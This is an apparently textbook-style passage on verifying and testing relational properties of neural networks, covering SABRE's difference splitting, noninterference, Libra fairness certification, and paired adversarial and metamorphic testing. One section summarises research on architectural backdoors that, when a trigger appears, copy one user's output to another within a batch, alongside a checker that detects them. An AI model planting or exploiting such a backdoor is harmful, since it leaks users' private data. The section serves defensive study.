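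With batches of five images, which are small enough for RaVeN to handle, RABBit certified 3 to 16 points more than RaVeN on five networks. Suresh and colleagues call RABBit sound but incomplete, since it examines only some groups of images before time runs out and its final program still relies on linear bounds.

### Splitting the sign of a difference

Difference variables are less natural to split on when both inputs share a perturbation, because the perturbation cancels: (x₁ + d) − (x₂ + d) = x₁ − x₂. Every difference entering the first ReLU layer is therefore a constant with a known sign, so only differences in deeper layers can be split.

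In global robustness the two executions are interchangeable, so any difference between them that can be positive can also be negative. Splitting on the sign of Δc replaces RaVeN's two lines with 0 ≤ Δd ≤ Δc when Δc ≥ 0 and Δc ≤ Δd ≤ 0 when Δc ≤ 0, which removes the error the lines introduce.

The three-ReLU network of Wang and colleagues shows the effect. There, the two lines bound the change in h₁ − h₂ by 0.25, while the true limit is 0.2, and the whole error comes from h₁. Let c₁ be the input of h₁ in the first copy and Δc₁ the difference between the copies. The table shows the range of the change in h₁ − h₂ for different splits at h₁:

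| Split | Case | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| Neuron in the first copy | c₁ ≥ 0 | −0.25 to 0.2 |
| Neuron in the first copy | c₁ ≤ 0 | −0.25 to 0.15 |
| Difference | Δc₁ ≥ 0 | −0.1375 to 0.2 |
| Difference | Δc₁ ≤ 0 | −0.2 to 0.1375 |

Splitting on the difference between the two copies brings both ends of the bound to at most 0.2 in magnitude. The last ReLU cannot increase a difference, so the output difference is at most 0.2, and this bound is exact. Splitting the neuron in the first copy tightens only the upper end. To tighten the lower end, a verifier must also split the neuron in the second copy, which makes four cases instead of two.

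Fukuda and colleagues compare the two kinds of split on a tiny network of their own. Splitting an individual neuron leaves the output difference between −0.15 and 0.15, while splitting a difference variable narrows it to between −0.067 and 0.15. The second range presumably covers only one of the two cases. Swapping the executions reverses the sign of the output difference, so if the range held for every pair, the difference could not exceed 0.067 in either direction. By the same symmetry, the other case would give −0.15 to 0.067, so the two cases together still allow a difference of 0.15. The split still helps because, for δ = 0.1, for example, the lower end of the first case is already within the tolerance and only the upper end needs more work.

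Difference variables help most when the property limits a numerical gap. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, found that tracking differences did not help prove that two networks always choose the same label. They argue that this limitation applies no matter how a verifier represents the differences.

### SABRE's linear program and search

For each problem, SABRE solves two linear programs, one for the smallest output difference and one for the largest. Both use the input and affine constraints from the interleaving twin-network encoding and replace the exact ReLUs with straight lines. The two lines bound every difference whose sign is undetermined, and RaVeN's rules for active and inactive neurons tighten these bounds. The remaining constraints fix the sign of every difference SABRE has already split on.

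The search is ordinary branch and bound with a queue of undecided cases. SABRE proves a case if the whole range of the output difference lies between −δ and δ. Otherwise it runs the real network on the candidate pair of inputs and, if the pair is not a real counterexample, splits on the sign of a difference variable. If the queue empties, global robustness holds. The linear program enforces the input constraints exactly, so the candidate is always a permitted pair and only its outputs need checking. Its hidden values come from the relaxation, so the pair may not have the case's assumed signs in the real network, but it still refutes the property if its outputs are too far apart.

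The published algorithm queues both cases of the first split, Δc ≥ 0 and Δc ≤ 0. Proving one would be enough, because swapping the copies turns one case into the other.

### Choosing which difference to split

SABRE estimates the benefit of each split from the dual of its linear program. It extends BaBSR, the dual-based score that Bunel and colleagues devised for neurons in a single execution.

In SABRE's dual, a difference variable with range [l, u] contributes a penalty of

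|B| · (−lu)/(u − l),

where B is the weight with which the neuron's output difference affects the final bound. The fraction is the largest error of the two lines. Suppose two difference variables both range over [−0.1, 0.1], so each has an error of 0.05. If their weights are 3 and 1, their penalties are 0.15 and 0.05, and splitting the first looks more promising.

A split removes the penalty and changes the slopes at that neuron. Because Δc = c − c′, it can also change the neuron's bounds in each copy, so the score includes the corresponding terms for both copies. One backward pass computes all the values, after which scoring each candidate takes constant time. The score is an estimate because it ignores how the new slopes would change the terms of earlier layers.

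### Why SABRE is incomplete

Fixing the sign of every difference does not fix the sign of any neuron's own input, so a search can run out of splits without deciding the property. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so for ε = 0.1 its output changes by at most 0.1, but the two lines give a bound of 0.2. Suppose SABRE splits on the sign of Δx = x − x′. When Δx ≥ 0, the first ReLU's output can rise by up to Δx and the second's can fall by up to Δx, so the bound is 2Δx, which is still 0.2 when Δx = 0.1. The sign of Δx fixes the signs of both ReLUs' input differences, so SABRE has nothing left to split. It therefore cannot prove global robustness for δ = 0.15, and it cannot find a counterexample because the property is true. Fixing the signs of x and x′ would make both copies linear and give a bound of 0.1 in every case.

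Fukuda and colleagues accept this limitation because a reasonably difficult problem usually has more difference variables than SABRE can split in the time allowed. Their results support this, since the problems SABRE solved took an average of 24 to 116 cases, depending on the dataset, in networks with hundreds or thousands of neurons. They leave mixing the two kinds of split to future work because it would need a rule for when to switch between them.

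### Results on 817 problems

The tests cover 817 global robustness problems on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons. RABBit handles a different property, so Fukuda and colleagues could not run it on these problems. Instead, they wrote two versions of the search that split individual neurons. One uses the ordinary BaBSR score, which resembles RABBit's strategy, and the other uses SABRE's dual. A third version splits differences at random. Every search starts with RaVeN, so the last four columns count only problems that RaVeN left unsolved.

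| Networks | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | SABRE | Neurons, BaBSR score | Neurons, SABRE's dual | Random differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 | 9 | 44 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23 | 27 | 44 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28 | 31 | 8 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 | 23 | 9 |
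| Total | | 817 | 115 | 204 | 93 | 98 | 116 |

RaVeN solves 115 problems and SABRE another 204, for a total of 319 out of 817, or about 39%. The other 498 were still undecided at the time limit, which was 7 minutes for ACAS Xu, 10 minutes for MNIST and 30 minutes to two hours for the rest. The published counts don't separate proofs from counterexamples. The paper also doesn't state the δ used in these tests, so readers can't tell from the text alone how strict the proved guarantees are.

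On ACAS Xu and both MNIST networks, splitting random differences solved more problems than splitting carefully chosen neurons, so much of SABRE's lead there comes from splitting differences instead of neurons. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, random differences did much worse than chosen neurons, and SABRE's 33 solved problems on GTSRB depended on the score it uses to choose differences.

Another experiment compared the largest ε that each method could certify. On many ACAS Xu and fully connected MNIST problems, SABRE certified some perturbation while the other methods certified none. On GTSRB, SABRE and the version with the BaBSR score each did best on five problems. Across all datasets, SABRE's average advantage was between 0.26 and 0.38 standard deviations, depending on the competitor. Fukuda and colleagues call this moderate, but by the usual convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

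### The reversal on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, individual neurons were the better choice overall, mainly because of the problems with the smallest ε:

| ε | Neurons, BaBSR score | Neurons, SABRE's dual | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| 2/256 | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 3/256 | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Fukuda and colleagues explain that a small ε produces narrow ranges for the differences, so a difference split removes little error. This fits the error formula for the two lines, in which the error shrinks with ε.

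They say the reversal appears only on CIFAR-10 because its network has many more unstable ReLUs than the similar networks for MNIST and GTSRB, so each difference split brings only a small local improvement. They give no counts of unstable ReLUs for the three networks. When ε rose from 1/256 to 3/256, the domain also grew, from 2/256–4/256 either side of each pixel's starting value to 6/256–12/256, and the time limit rose from 30 minutes to two hours. The table therefore cannot show how much of the change comes from ε alone.

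### A global property on a small box

A proof of global robustness covers only the inputs in its domain D. For the image networks, Fukuda and colleagues define D as a box around a seed image, letting each pixel vary by at most 2/256 to 12/256. For a 28 × 28 image, even the largest box contains less than one part in 10⁸⁰⁰ of all possible images.

A proof on such a box shows that one chosen output differs by at most δ between any two slightly altered versions of an image that are at most ε apart. This is stronger than comparing each version with the seed alone. The box extends two to four times ε from the seed, so two to four steps of at most ε lead from the seed to any image in it, and the output stays within 2δ to 4δ of its value at the seed over the whole box. But the proof does not apply to a different photograph, so covering a dataset would take a separate proof for every image, as with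 local robustness.

The ACAS Xu problems come closer to a global claim, because their domains are the operating ranges from the original benchmark. Athavale and colleagues' tool TwoSafe covers all admissible inputs on which the network is confident, for networks with up to 500 ReLUs and 561 inputs. SABRE handled a much larger network, with 9,518 neurons, but its proofs about images cover a far smaller share of the possible inputs than TwoSafe's proofs do.

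## Proving that an output does not depend on an input

SABRE proves bounds on how much an output can change when every input changes a little. Noninterference instead requires the output to stay the same whatever value one part of the input takes, as long as the rest of the input stays fixed.

With p for the public part of the input and s for the secret part, exact noninterference is the earlier formula f(p, s) = f(p, s′). Noninterference with tolerance δ requires only that

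|f(p, s) − f(p, s′)| ≤ δ for all p, s and s′.

The smallest δ for which the property holds is the largest effect the secret can have on the output. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, use the same quantity to measure how relevant a feature is to a model.

Any tool that compares two networks on the same input can check exact noninterference. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) builds the two networks from a single network f. Both receive (p, s, s′), but the first ignores s′ and the second ignores s. They compute the same function exactly when f satisfies noninterference. Comparing every secret with one default value is enough for exact noninterference, but if each output may differ from the default's by up to ε, the outputs for two secrets can differ by up to 2ε. For example, f(p, s) = s on [−1, 1] always stays within 1 of its value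 at s = 0, but its outputs at s = −1 and s = 1 are 2 apart.

Wurm considers exact noninterference the wrong requirement for a trained network. If the secret correlates with anything in the training data, the network will usually learn some dependence on it. That dependence is often too small to matter, but a yes-or-no test still fails the network. Wurm adds that the version with a tolerance belongs to a harder complexity class. That can't apply to the inequality above, which is still a single "for all" claim about pairs of inputs. By Wurm's own general lemma, such claims are in the same class as exact noninterference.

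### Missing paths and cancelling paths

The simplest proof of noninterference uses only the computation graph. If no path leads from s to the output, the output cannot depend on s, whatever the weights are. This property, structural independence, can be checked in one pass through the graph.

An output is functionally independent of an input s if it never changes with s, even if the network has paths from s to the output. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) gives a formula in which x₁ appears but never affects the result. Two of its conditions are "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅" and "not x₁ or not x₂ or x₅", which together are equivalent to "not x₂ or x₅".

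The same thing can happen in a ReLU network:

f(x, s) = ReLU(x + s) − ReLU(−x − s) − ReLU(s) + ReLU(−s).

For any number a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a. The first two terms equal x + s and the last two equal −s, so the output is x. Tracing paths still reports a dependence on s, because s feeds all four neurons. The same false alarm occurred with the four-line program that added a secret and later subtracted it.

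Tracking differences does better than tracing paths, but not well enough. Let x range over [−1, 1] and s over [0, 1], and compare two executions with the same x and with secrets s and s′. The difference Δs = s − s′ lies in [−1, 1]. ReLU(s) is always active, so its output difference is Δs, and ReLU(−s) is always inactive, so its output difference is 0. The other two ReLUs are unstable, with input differences Δs and −Δs. For their output differences Δd₁ and Δd₂, the two lines give

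Δd₁ ≤ (Δs + 1)/2 and Δd₂ ≥ −(Δs + 1)/2.

Since Δd₁ − Δd₂ is at most Δs + 1, the output difference Δd₁ − Δd₂ − Δs is at most (Δs + 1) − Δs = 1. By symmetry, it is at least −1. The true effect of s is 0.

Adding triangles for each copy leaves the bound at 1. Splitting on the sign of Δs, as SABRE would, makes the two lines exact at Δs = 0 but still allows a difference of 1 when Δs = 1. Adding the triangles to this split lowers the bound to 6/7. At that point every difference has a known sign, so SABRE has no signs left to split on.

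Splitting on the sign of x + s in one copy and x + s′ in the other proves that the output does not depend on s. If x + s ≥ 0, the first copy's output is (x + s) − 0 − s = x. If x + s ≤ 0, it is 0 − (−x − s) − s = x. The second copy also outputs x in both cases, so the difference is exactly 0 in all four combinations.

### Why zero is a hard bound to prove

Most verification problems leave some room for error. If the true change is 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.15, a bound of 0.14 is good enough. When the tolerance is 0, any error that reaches the output prevents a proof. In the cancelling network, the lines allow each unstable neuron an output difference of 0.5 even when its input difference is 0. They therefore allow the network's output difference to reach the bound of 1 even at s = s′, where the two executions are identical.

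Cutting the input region into smaller boxes shrinks this error, so the method can prove any positive tolerance given enough time. The error never reaches zero, because some box always contains points where x + s = 0, and the two neurons stay unstable there. A search with δ = 0 would never finish, since it can neither prove the property nor find a counterexample. Splitting on the signs of neurons does finish, but in a large network it may have to split on almost every unstable neuron that the secret can affect.

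The proof above treats x and s as exact real numbers, but computers round. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 1 − 1 gives 0.10000000000000009. A computer running the cancelling network with x = 0.1 would return slightly different outputs for s = 0 and s = 1, so anyone who sees all the digits can tell the two secrets apart. Structural independence avoids this problem because a value that never enters the computation cannot affect the rounding.

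### Fairness by partitioning the input space

In decisions about people, the secret is usually a sensitive attribute such as age or race, and changing it must never change the label, though it may change the score. Boetius and Leue call this dependency fairness and encode it with one copy of the network for each value of the attribute. In *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*, Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) call it causal fairness and check it with a single copy.

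The basic method works backwards from the labels. Suppose a network denies credit to people over 60 who ask for more than 10,000, and approves everybody else. The method first finds the set of inputs that get each label. It then drops age from both sets, which leaves "more than 10,000" for denials and "any amount" for approvals. These sets overlap above 10,000, so some people who request the same amount get different answers because of their age. If the sets did not overlap, the amount alone would determine the decision and the network would be fair.

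Finding these sets exactly can require following both branches of every ReLU. The tool Libra, by Urban and colleagues, reduces the work by first dividing the input space into boxes. It cuts only along the non-sensitive inputs, so each box contains every possible age, and two applicants who differ only in age always fall in the same box. If they fell in different boxes, checking each box separately could miss a difference in their decisions. Libra can therefore check the boxes independently and in parallel.

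Libra treats each box in one of four ways:

- If a fast forward analysis shows that only one label is possible, the box is fair.
- If at most U ReLUs remain unstable, Libra runs the exact backward analysis.
- If more remain unstable, Libra cuts the box in half.
- If the box has already reached a minimum size L, Libra sets it aside without an answer.

In the paper's small example, a network with four hidden neurons takes a credit amount and an age, both scaled to between 0 and 1. With U = 2 and L = 0.25, Libra proves the network fair for amounts up to 0.5. It finds bias for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75, which make up 21% of the input space, and sets aside amounts above 0.75. A larger U or a smaller L would let it continue there.

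To test Libra on real data, Urban and colleagues first built training sets with no bias at all. They took the largest group in the German Credit data, copied it for every other value of the sensitive attribute, and discarded the rest. A second version contained deliberate bias against people of 60 and over who requested more than €1,000. They trained networks with 17 inputs and 20 hidden neurons on each version and measured the share of the input space where age changes the decision:

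| Requested credit | Trained on fair data (median) | Trained on biased data (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €1,000 | 0.19% | 0.45% |
| Over €1,000 | 6.7% | 23.4% |

Libra detected the deliberate bias, but every network trained on fair data was also biased somewhere. Requests up to €1,000 make up only 4% of the input space, so the first row is less reassuring than it looks: age changes the decision in almost 5% of that part. (The figures are estimates, since Libra measures each biased region by the size of a box around it.)

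This result is unsurprising because the requirement is so strict. If age shifts the score even slightly at a point on the decision boundary, an applicant there gets one answer when young and another when old. A network can therefore satisfy the requirement only if its boundary does not move with age. Athavale and colleagues avoid this problem by using a confidence threshold to ignore decisions close to the boundary.

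The exact analysis was also slow for such small networks. With one of the three forward analyses that Urban and colleagues compared, median times ranged from about one to 16 minutes, but the slowest network took almost seven hours to analyze. On the COMPAS data on reoffending, answering one question about networks of the same size took up to 52 hours.

Percentages like those in the table are more informative than a failed proof. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) proposed counting the inputs on which a property holds, for instance to find out whether a network's predictions change significantly when the gender in a record is changed. The method translates the network into a logical formula and estimates the number of solutions, with a guarantee on the error. Exact counting is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard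 as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula.

### Users who share a batch

Companies that run large models usually batch several users' requests to make better use of the hardware. One pass takes the inputs x₁, …, x_B of B users and returns the outputs y₁, …, y_B. Each user expects their output to depend only on their own input. This property is noninterference, with one user's request as the public input and the other users' requests as the secret inputs.

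*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) shows that anyone who can edit a model's computation graph can break the isolation between users in a batch. A few extra operations, which do nothing until a chosen trigger appears in a request, can copy one user's output to another user. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the paper's defence is to prove from the graph that one user's output does not depend on another's input.

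The checker labels every number in the computation with the users whose data may have influenced it. A full list of users for each number would take too much memory, so the checker keeps only the smallest and the largest user number. Data from user 3 starts with the label (3, 3). Model weights get the neutral label (+∞, −∞). When an operation combines two numbers, the result takes the smaller of the two minimums and the larger of the two maximums:

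- User 3's data times a weight has the label (3, 3).
- User 3's data plus user 5's data has the label (3, 5).

If a label's first entry is smaller than its second, data from at least two users is involved. No later operation can narrow such a label, so mixed data is never labeled as one user's. Each type of operation needs a rule for passing on labels. A ReLU keeps its input's label, a matrix multiplication combines the labels of all the values it adds up, and an operation that rearranges data rearranges the labels in the same way. At the end, the checker compares the labels of each user's output with that user's number.

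This proves structural independence, so it holds for any weights. However, the checker does not account for weights that cancel an input's effect. If x belonged to user 1 and s to user 2, it would label the cancelling network's output (1, 2) and raise a false alarm. Such false alarms matter little here, because there is no reason for a normal model to mix two users' data and then remove one user's. Some systems built around language-model agents use similar labels to control where information may flow.

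Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from 519 public repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The checker proved that 361 files keep users' data separate and found leaks in 269. The other 1,050 got neither result, which could happen for several reasons, such as the checker having no rule for an operation in the file.

None of the 269 leaks appears to be deliberate. They come from a standard operation called DynamicQuantizeLinear, which rounds numbers to 256 levels to save memory and time. It chooses the spacing of the levels from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch. If the values run from 0 to 2.55, the levels are 0.01 apart, and one user's value of 1.23 stays as it is. If another user's request contributes a value of 25.5, the spacing grows to 0.1 and 1.23 becomes 1.2, which changes the first user's result. Küchler and colleagues think this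 leak may be difficult to exploit.

Each proof covers a single fixed set of input sizes, so a backdoor that activates only at another size would go undetected unless the operator checks every variant it runs. The checker does not cover models whose internal array sizes depend on the data, and it ignores indirect channels such as response time. The guarantee also depends on the server correctly handling data stored between passes. Within these limits, the method scales far better than any verifier that reasons about ReLUs, and the most complex models took less than 30 minutes to check on one machine without a GPU.

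### Features that do not matter for one decision

Another use of noninterference is to explain a single decision. Given an input x₀ and its label, the aim is to find a set of features that can take any values without changing the label, as long as the other features keep their values from x₀. The fixed features explain the decision because they are sufficient to produce it.

Fixing x₀ makes this an ordinary property of one execution, as in local robustness. It is also easier to verify with relaxations than exact noninterference, because the freed features may change the scores as long as the predicted label keeps the highest score, and its lead leaves room for approximation error. But *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes that the question is NP-hard in general. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* limits each chosen feature to a small range around its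 original value.

The features must be tested together. Suppose a network approves anyone who has a salary or savings, and an applicant has both. Either feature can vary alone without changing the answer, but if both vary, the applicant may have neither and be rejected. The procedure in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) therefore keeps a growing set of features that are free to vary. At each step it proposes more features and calls a verifier to check whether the old and new ones can all vary at once without changing the output.

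*FAME* (2026) certifies a whole group of features with one set of linear bounds. For each wrong label, the bounds give an upper limit on how far that label's score can exceed the predicted label's score. This limit is a baseline at x₀ plus, for each freed feature, the most that feature can add by moving to one end of its range. The group is safe if the limit is below zero for every wrong label. With a baseline of −1 and contributions of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, any two of the features can vary together, but the bounds cannot certify all three, because the limit would be 0.2. If the baseline is zero or more, the bounds are too loose to free any feature.

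### What the permitted inputs can reveal

A proof of noninterference does not cover what an observer can infer from the permitted inputs. Urban and colleagues give the example of a credit model that never receives an applicant's race but uses the ZIP code in its place.

Suppose that 80% of group A and 20% of group B live in the north of a city, and that a lender approves everybody from the north and nobody from the south. Group membership is not an input, so exact noninterference holds automatically, but the lender still approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B. If the groups are equally large, somebody who learns only that an applicant was approved can guess group A and be right 80% of the time.

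Equal approval rates are a different requirement, called demographic parity, which means that the decision is statistically independent of the group. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish such statistical notions of irrelevance, which depend on the population, from functional ones, which depend only on the model. Neither implies the other here. If half of each group lived in the north and half in the south, a lender who approved all northerners in group A, all southerners in group B and no one else would approve 50% of each group. This would satisfy demographic parity, but every decision would depend on the applicant's group.

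Noninterference guarantees that somebody who already knows the public input learns nothing more about the secret from the output. In the first example, once we know that an applicant lives in the north, the approval adds no information about their group. With a positive tolerance the guarantee is weaker, because small differences in the output may still reveal the secret to anybody who can see them.

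Libra also allows a stricter specification that treats the ZIP code as sensitive, and the lender's rule would then fail. But many features correlate a little with race or gender, and making all of them sensitive may leave the network with too few usable inputs. Urban and colleagues add that a network trained on data from few women may be less accurate for women even if it never uses gender, which noninterference does not prevent. They also describe cases where a lender intends age to matter, such as large loans to applicants above a certain age, so removing its influence would be a mistake.

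The objection is much weaker for users who share a batch. Each recipient of an output also sent the public input, so they cannot learn anything about other people's requests from the reply that they could not already learn from their own request.

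## Searching for inputs that jointly violate a property

A proof of noninterference must cover every value of the secret, but two inputs are enough to refute noninterference, and anyone can check them by running the network twice. Likewise, k inputs are enough to refute any k-safety property, and anyone can check them by running the network k times, no matter how they were found. A search can therefore use random changes, gradients or the results of a failed proof, and it works on models far too large for the verifiers described so far.

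Software engineers call one form of this search metamorphic testing. T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 1998 for programs whose correct output nobody knows in advance. For example, we may not know how many results a database query should return, but weakening its condition should not reduce the number. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) defines a metamorphic relation as an implication from a relation between inputs to a relation between outputs, the same form as the general formula Φ ⇒ Ψ for k-safety properties.

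### NOMOS

NOMOS, a tool by Christakis and colleagues, applies metamorphic testing to machine-learning models. A user writes a precondition on the inputs, some Python code that runs the model, and a postcondition on the outputs. The following specification is for a model trained on the COMPAS data to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It requires that the predicted risk never falls when the defendant's number of felonies rises. The variable names are changed for readability, and a line that imports the model and data is left out.

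```
 1  input c1;
 2  var n1 := getFeat(c1, 1);
 3  var n2 := n1 + randInt(1, 10);
 4  var c2 := setFeat(c1, 1, n2);
 5  requires n2 <= 20;
 6  output risk1;
 7  output risk2;
 8  {
 9      risk1 = predict(c1)
10      risk2 = predict(c2)
11  }
12  ensures risk1 <= risk2;
```

Line 1 picks a defendant from the test data. Lines 2 to 4 read feature 1, the number of felonies, and create a second defendant who is identical except for having one to ten more felonies. Line 5 rejects pairs in which either defendant has more than 20 felonies. The model then rates both defendants as low (0), medium (1) or high (2) risk, and line 12 compares the ratings.

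NOMOS turns this specification into a Python program that repeats these steps with new random choices until it has run a set number of valid tests. Christakis and colleagues wrote 30 properties for models in five domains: tabular data, images, speech, text and game playing. They used 5,000 tests per property and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Data | Model | Example of a property | Properties violated | Violations found |
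|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Neural network | More felonies, no lower risk | 7 of 12 | 960 |
| COMPAS | Decision tree | Same | 6 of 12 | 295 |
| German Credit | Neural network | Longer employment, no lower chance of credit | 6 of 10 | 295 |
| German Credit | Decision tree | Same | 6 of 10 | 287 |
| MNIST digits | Neural network | If the blurred image gets the right label, so does the sharp one | 1 of 1 | 22 |
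| Speech commands | Neural network | If the noisy recording gets the right label, so does the clean one | 1 of 1 | 14 |
| Hotel reviews | Neural network | More negative comments, no more positive rating | 4 of 4 | 3,288 |
| Lunar lander | Trained policy | Lower ground, no fewer landings | 2 of 2 | 3,459 |

Of the 30 properties, 24 were violated by at least one model. About 16% of the tests on hotel reviews found a new violation, but only 0.4% of those on digits did. Running 5,000 tests took a few seconds for a decision tree, 5 to 20 minutes for a neural network and up to four hours for the lander.

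Christakis and colleagues also trained the lander by starting some practice games from positions where the current policy had failed. They trained ten policies this way and ten normally, then compared the runs in pairs, using the least faulty version from each run. The policies that practiced from failures had fewer violations in eight pairs and the same number in two.

### Following the gradient in both inputs

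When violations are rare, most random changes to the inputs won't produce one. If the network's weights are available, gradients show which way to move the inputs.

For global robustness, the search tries to maximise f(x) − f(x′) over pairs in the domain that are at most ε apart. Each step moves x and x′ in the directions that increase this difference. If the new pair breaks the distance limit or leaves the domain, the search replaces it with the nearest permitted pair, which is called projection.

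Suppose somebody claims that the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), satisfies global robustness for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Start with both inputs at 0.3 and move each by 0.02 per step. The output rises with the input here, so x moves up and x′ moves down:

| Step | x | x′ | f(x) − f(x′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.08 |

After two steps the difference is 0.08 and the inputs are 0.08 apart, so this pair refutes the claim. A third step would put the inputs 0.12 apart, which is too far, so projection moves each back by 0.01, to 0.35 and 0.25. The difference is then 0.1, the true maximum.

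Whether the search finds a violation can depend on where it starts. At x = x′ = 0, both ReLUs have an input of exactly 0, where most software sets the slope to 0. Both gradients are then zero, so the search never moves, although violating pairs are close by. Searches therefore usually start from several random points.

### Fixed inputs and candidates from verifiers

An ordinary adversarial attack fixes one input and moves only the other, so it can miss violations that a paired search finds. For example, the function g(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is 0 for negative t and then rises to 1. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 again, if one input is fixed at −0.06, the other can reach at most 0.04. The outputs then differ by at most 0.04, and the attack fails.

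Now both inputs can move, starting from −0.06 and 0.04. The slope at −0.06 is zero, so only the second input takes a step, to 0.06. The inputs are now 0.12 apart, and projection moves them to −0.05 and 0.05. The next step and projection give −0.04 and 0.06, with an output difference of 0.06, which is a violation. The first input moves only through projection because its gradient is zero.

Hu, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness*, search for pairs of images that are close together but have different labels. Their method attacks one image while holding the other fixed, then swaps their roles, and repeats this for 100 rounds. Each attack begins with a small random change, which helps the search leave flat regions. The table compares it with the same attack on fixed test images:

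| Network | Fixed test image | Both images move |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 29.6% | 99.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 3.9% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 43.9% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 21.2% | 98.3% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that adversarial training gives little or no defence against paired attacks. Their results do not quite support this, because every nontrivial classifier has such pairs, as *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) also proves. A success rate near 100% therefore shows mainly that the search is good at reaching a decision boundary. The two columns also count different things. The first is a share of 10,000 test images, while the second comes from 100 searches, each checked after every round, so a search that succeeds early can count up to 100 times.

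A gradient search can also get stuck at a pair that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Hu and colleagues' second method adds random sampling to escape such points. Both methods started from the same 100 test images of each dataset. The second method found a more severe violation than the gradient method in 97 cases on the ordinary MNIST network, but in only 12 on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network.

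Verifiers can also supply candidate violations. SABRE, a tool by Fukuda and colleagues, runs solutions from its relaxation on the real network. In the running example, many pairs reach SABRE's bound of 0.1 in the relaxation. The solver may return x = 0.1 and x′ = 0, which violates δ = 0.05 on the real network, or x = x′ = 0, where the real difference is 0. Attacks can also help verifiers, as in VHAGaR, where an attack provides the exact solver's first lower bounds.

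### One perturbation for many inputs

A search for a universal perturbation changes only the shared perturbation d, so it has to trade off d's effects on different images. In a paired search, by contrast, the inputs can move anywhere in the domain until they reach a boundary.

The two images have margins 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d, where a negative margin means a wrong label. A search that tries to lower the sum of the margins makes no progress, because the sum is always 1. If a third image with margin 0.75 − d is added, the sum falls as d rises, so the search moves to d = 1. There, the second and third images get wrong labels, while the first image's margin grows to 1.5. Whether this perturbation violates the property depends on how many errors the user allows.

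A single pair of inputs that violates a property disproves it, but a perturbation that fools 70 of the images used to find it may fool a smaller share of other images, because the search fitted it to the first set. Testing it on new images avoids this bias. If it fools 70 of 100 new images drawn at random, Hoeffding's inequality gives 90% confidence that it fools more than 59% of all images.

### Pairs that differ in a protected attribute

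In fairness testing, the two inputs must differ in a sensitive feature such as age and agree on everything else. A typical tool picks two such records and changes their shared features together, searching for values that make the two predictions differ. The search space is often huge. For example, one dataset in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) allows about 4 × 10¹⁵ different records.

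The tools differ mainly in how they choose the next change. *MAFT* (2024) groups the data into clusters, takes starting records from each cluster in turn, and estimates gradients from the model's outputs, so it doesn't need the weights. Du and Chen's CausalFT, which works on top of other tools, uses the training data to estimate which other feature is most strongly affected by the sensitive one and also affects the label, and treats that feature specially. In Du and Chen's tests with six existing tools, eight datasets and four types of model, it improved the results in 1,209 of 1,296 cases, finding up to 420 more violations and adding at most about 270 seconds of running time.

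Part of this gain may come from a looser definition, since CausalFT lets the two records differ in the extra feature as well as the sensitive one. If the sensitive feature is age and the extra one is marital status, a pair could be a young single person and an older married one. Different decisions for these two would not show that age alone was the cause.

PyFair, the tool presented in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025), runs the network on a real input and records which branch each ReLU takes. It then uses a solver to find an input that takes a different branch. In the paper's small example, the first of two features is protected and the input [0, 5] gets label 0. The solver finds [6, 5], which differs only in the protected feature but gets label 1. PyFair can also search over both copies of a network at once, using a product network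 like those of Boetius and Leue. It found violations in models that earlier methods had retrained to reduce bias.

### Metamorphic tests for language models

Metamorphic testing also suits language models, because people can often say how two answers should relate when they cannot easily check either one. Cho and colleagues read through 1,024 papers and collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks, such as "a paraphrase should get the same answer". They built 36 of these into a tool called LLMorph. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), in *LLMORPH*, describe its design:

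1. Code or a language model changes the input, for instance by adding spaces, misspelling a word or paraphrasing the text.
2. The tested model answers both versions with the same instructions.
3. LLMorph compares the answers. For free text it uses a similarity score, and by default it treats answers as equivalent above 0.8 and as different below 0.4.

In one test, GPT-4o was given a passage about a glacier forming in an area called a cirque, and was asked which features glaciers form. It answered "unknown", which is right based on the passage alone. After LLMorph added some spaces, GPT-4o answered "cirque". Comparing the two answers didn't require knowing the correct one, only expecting that extra spaces make no difference.

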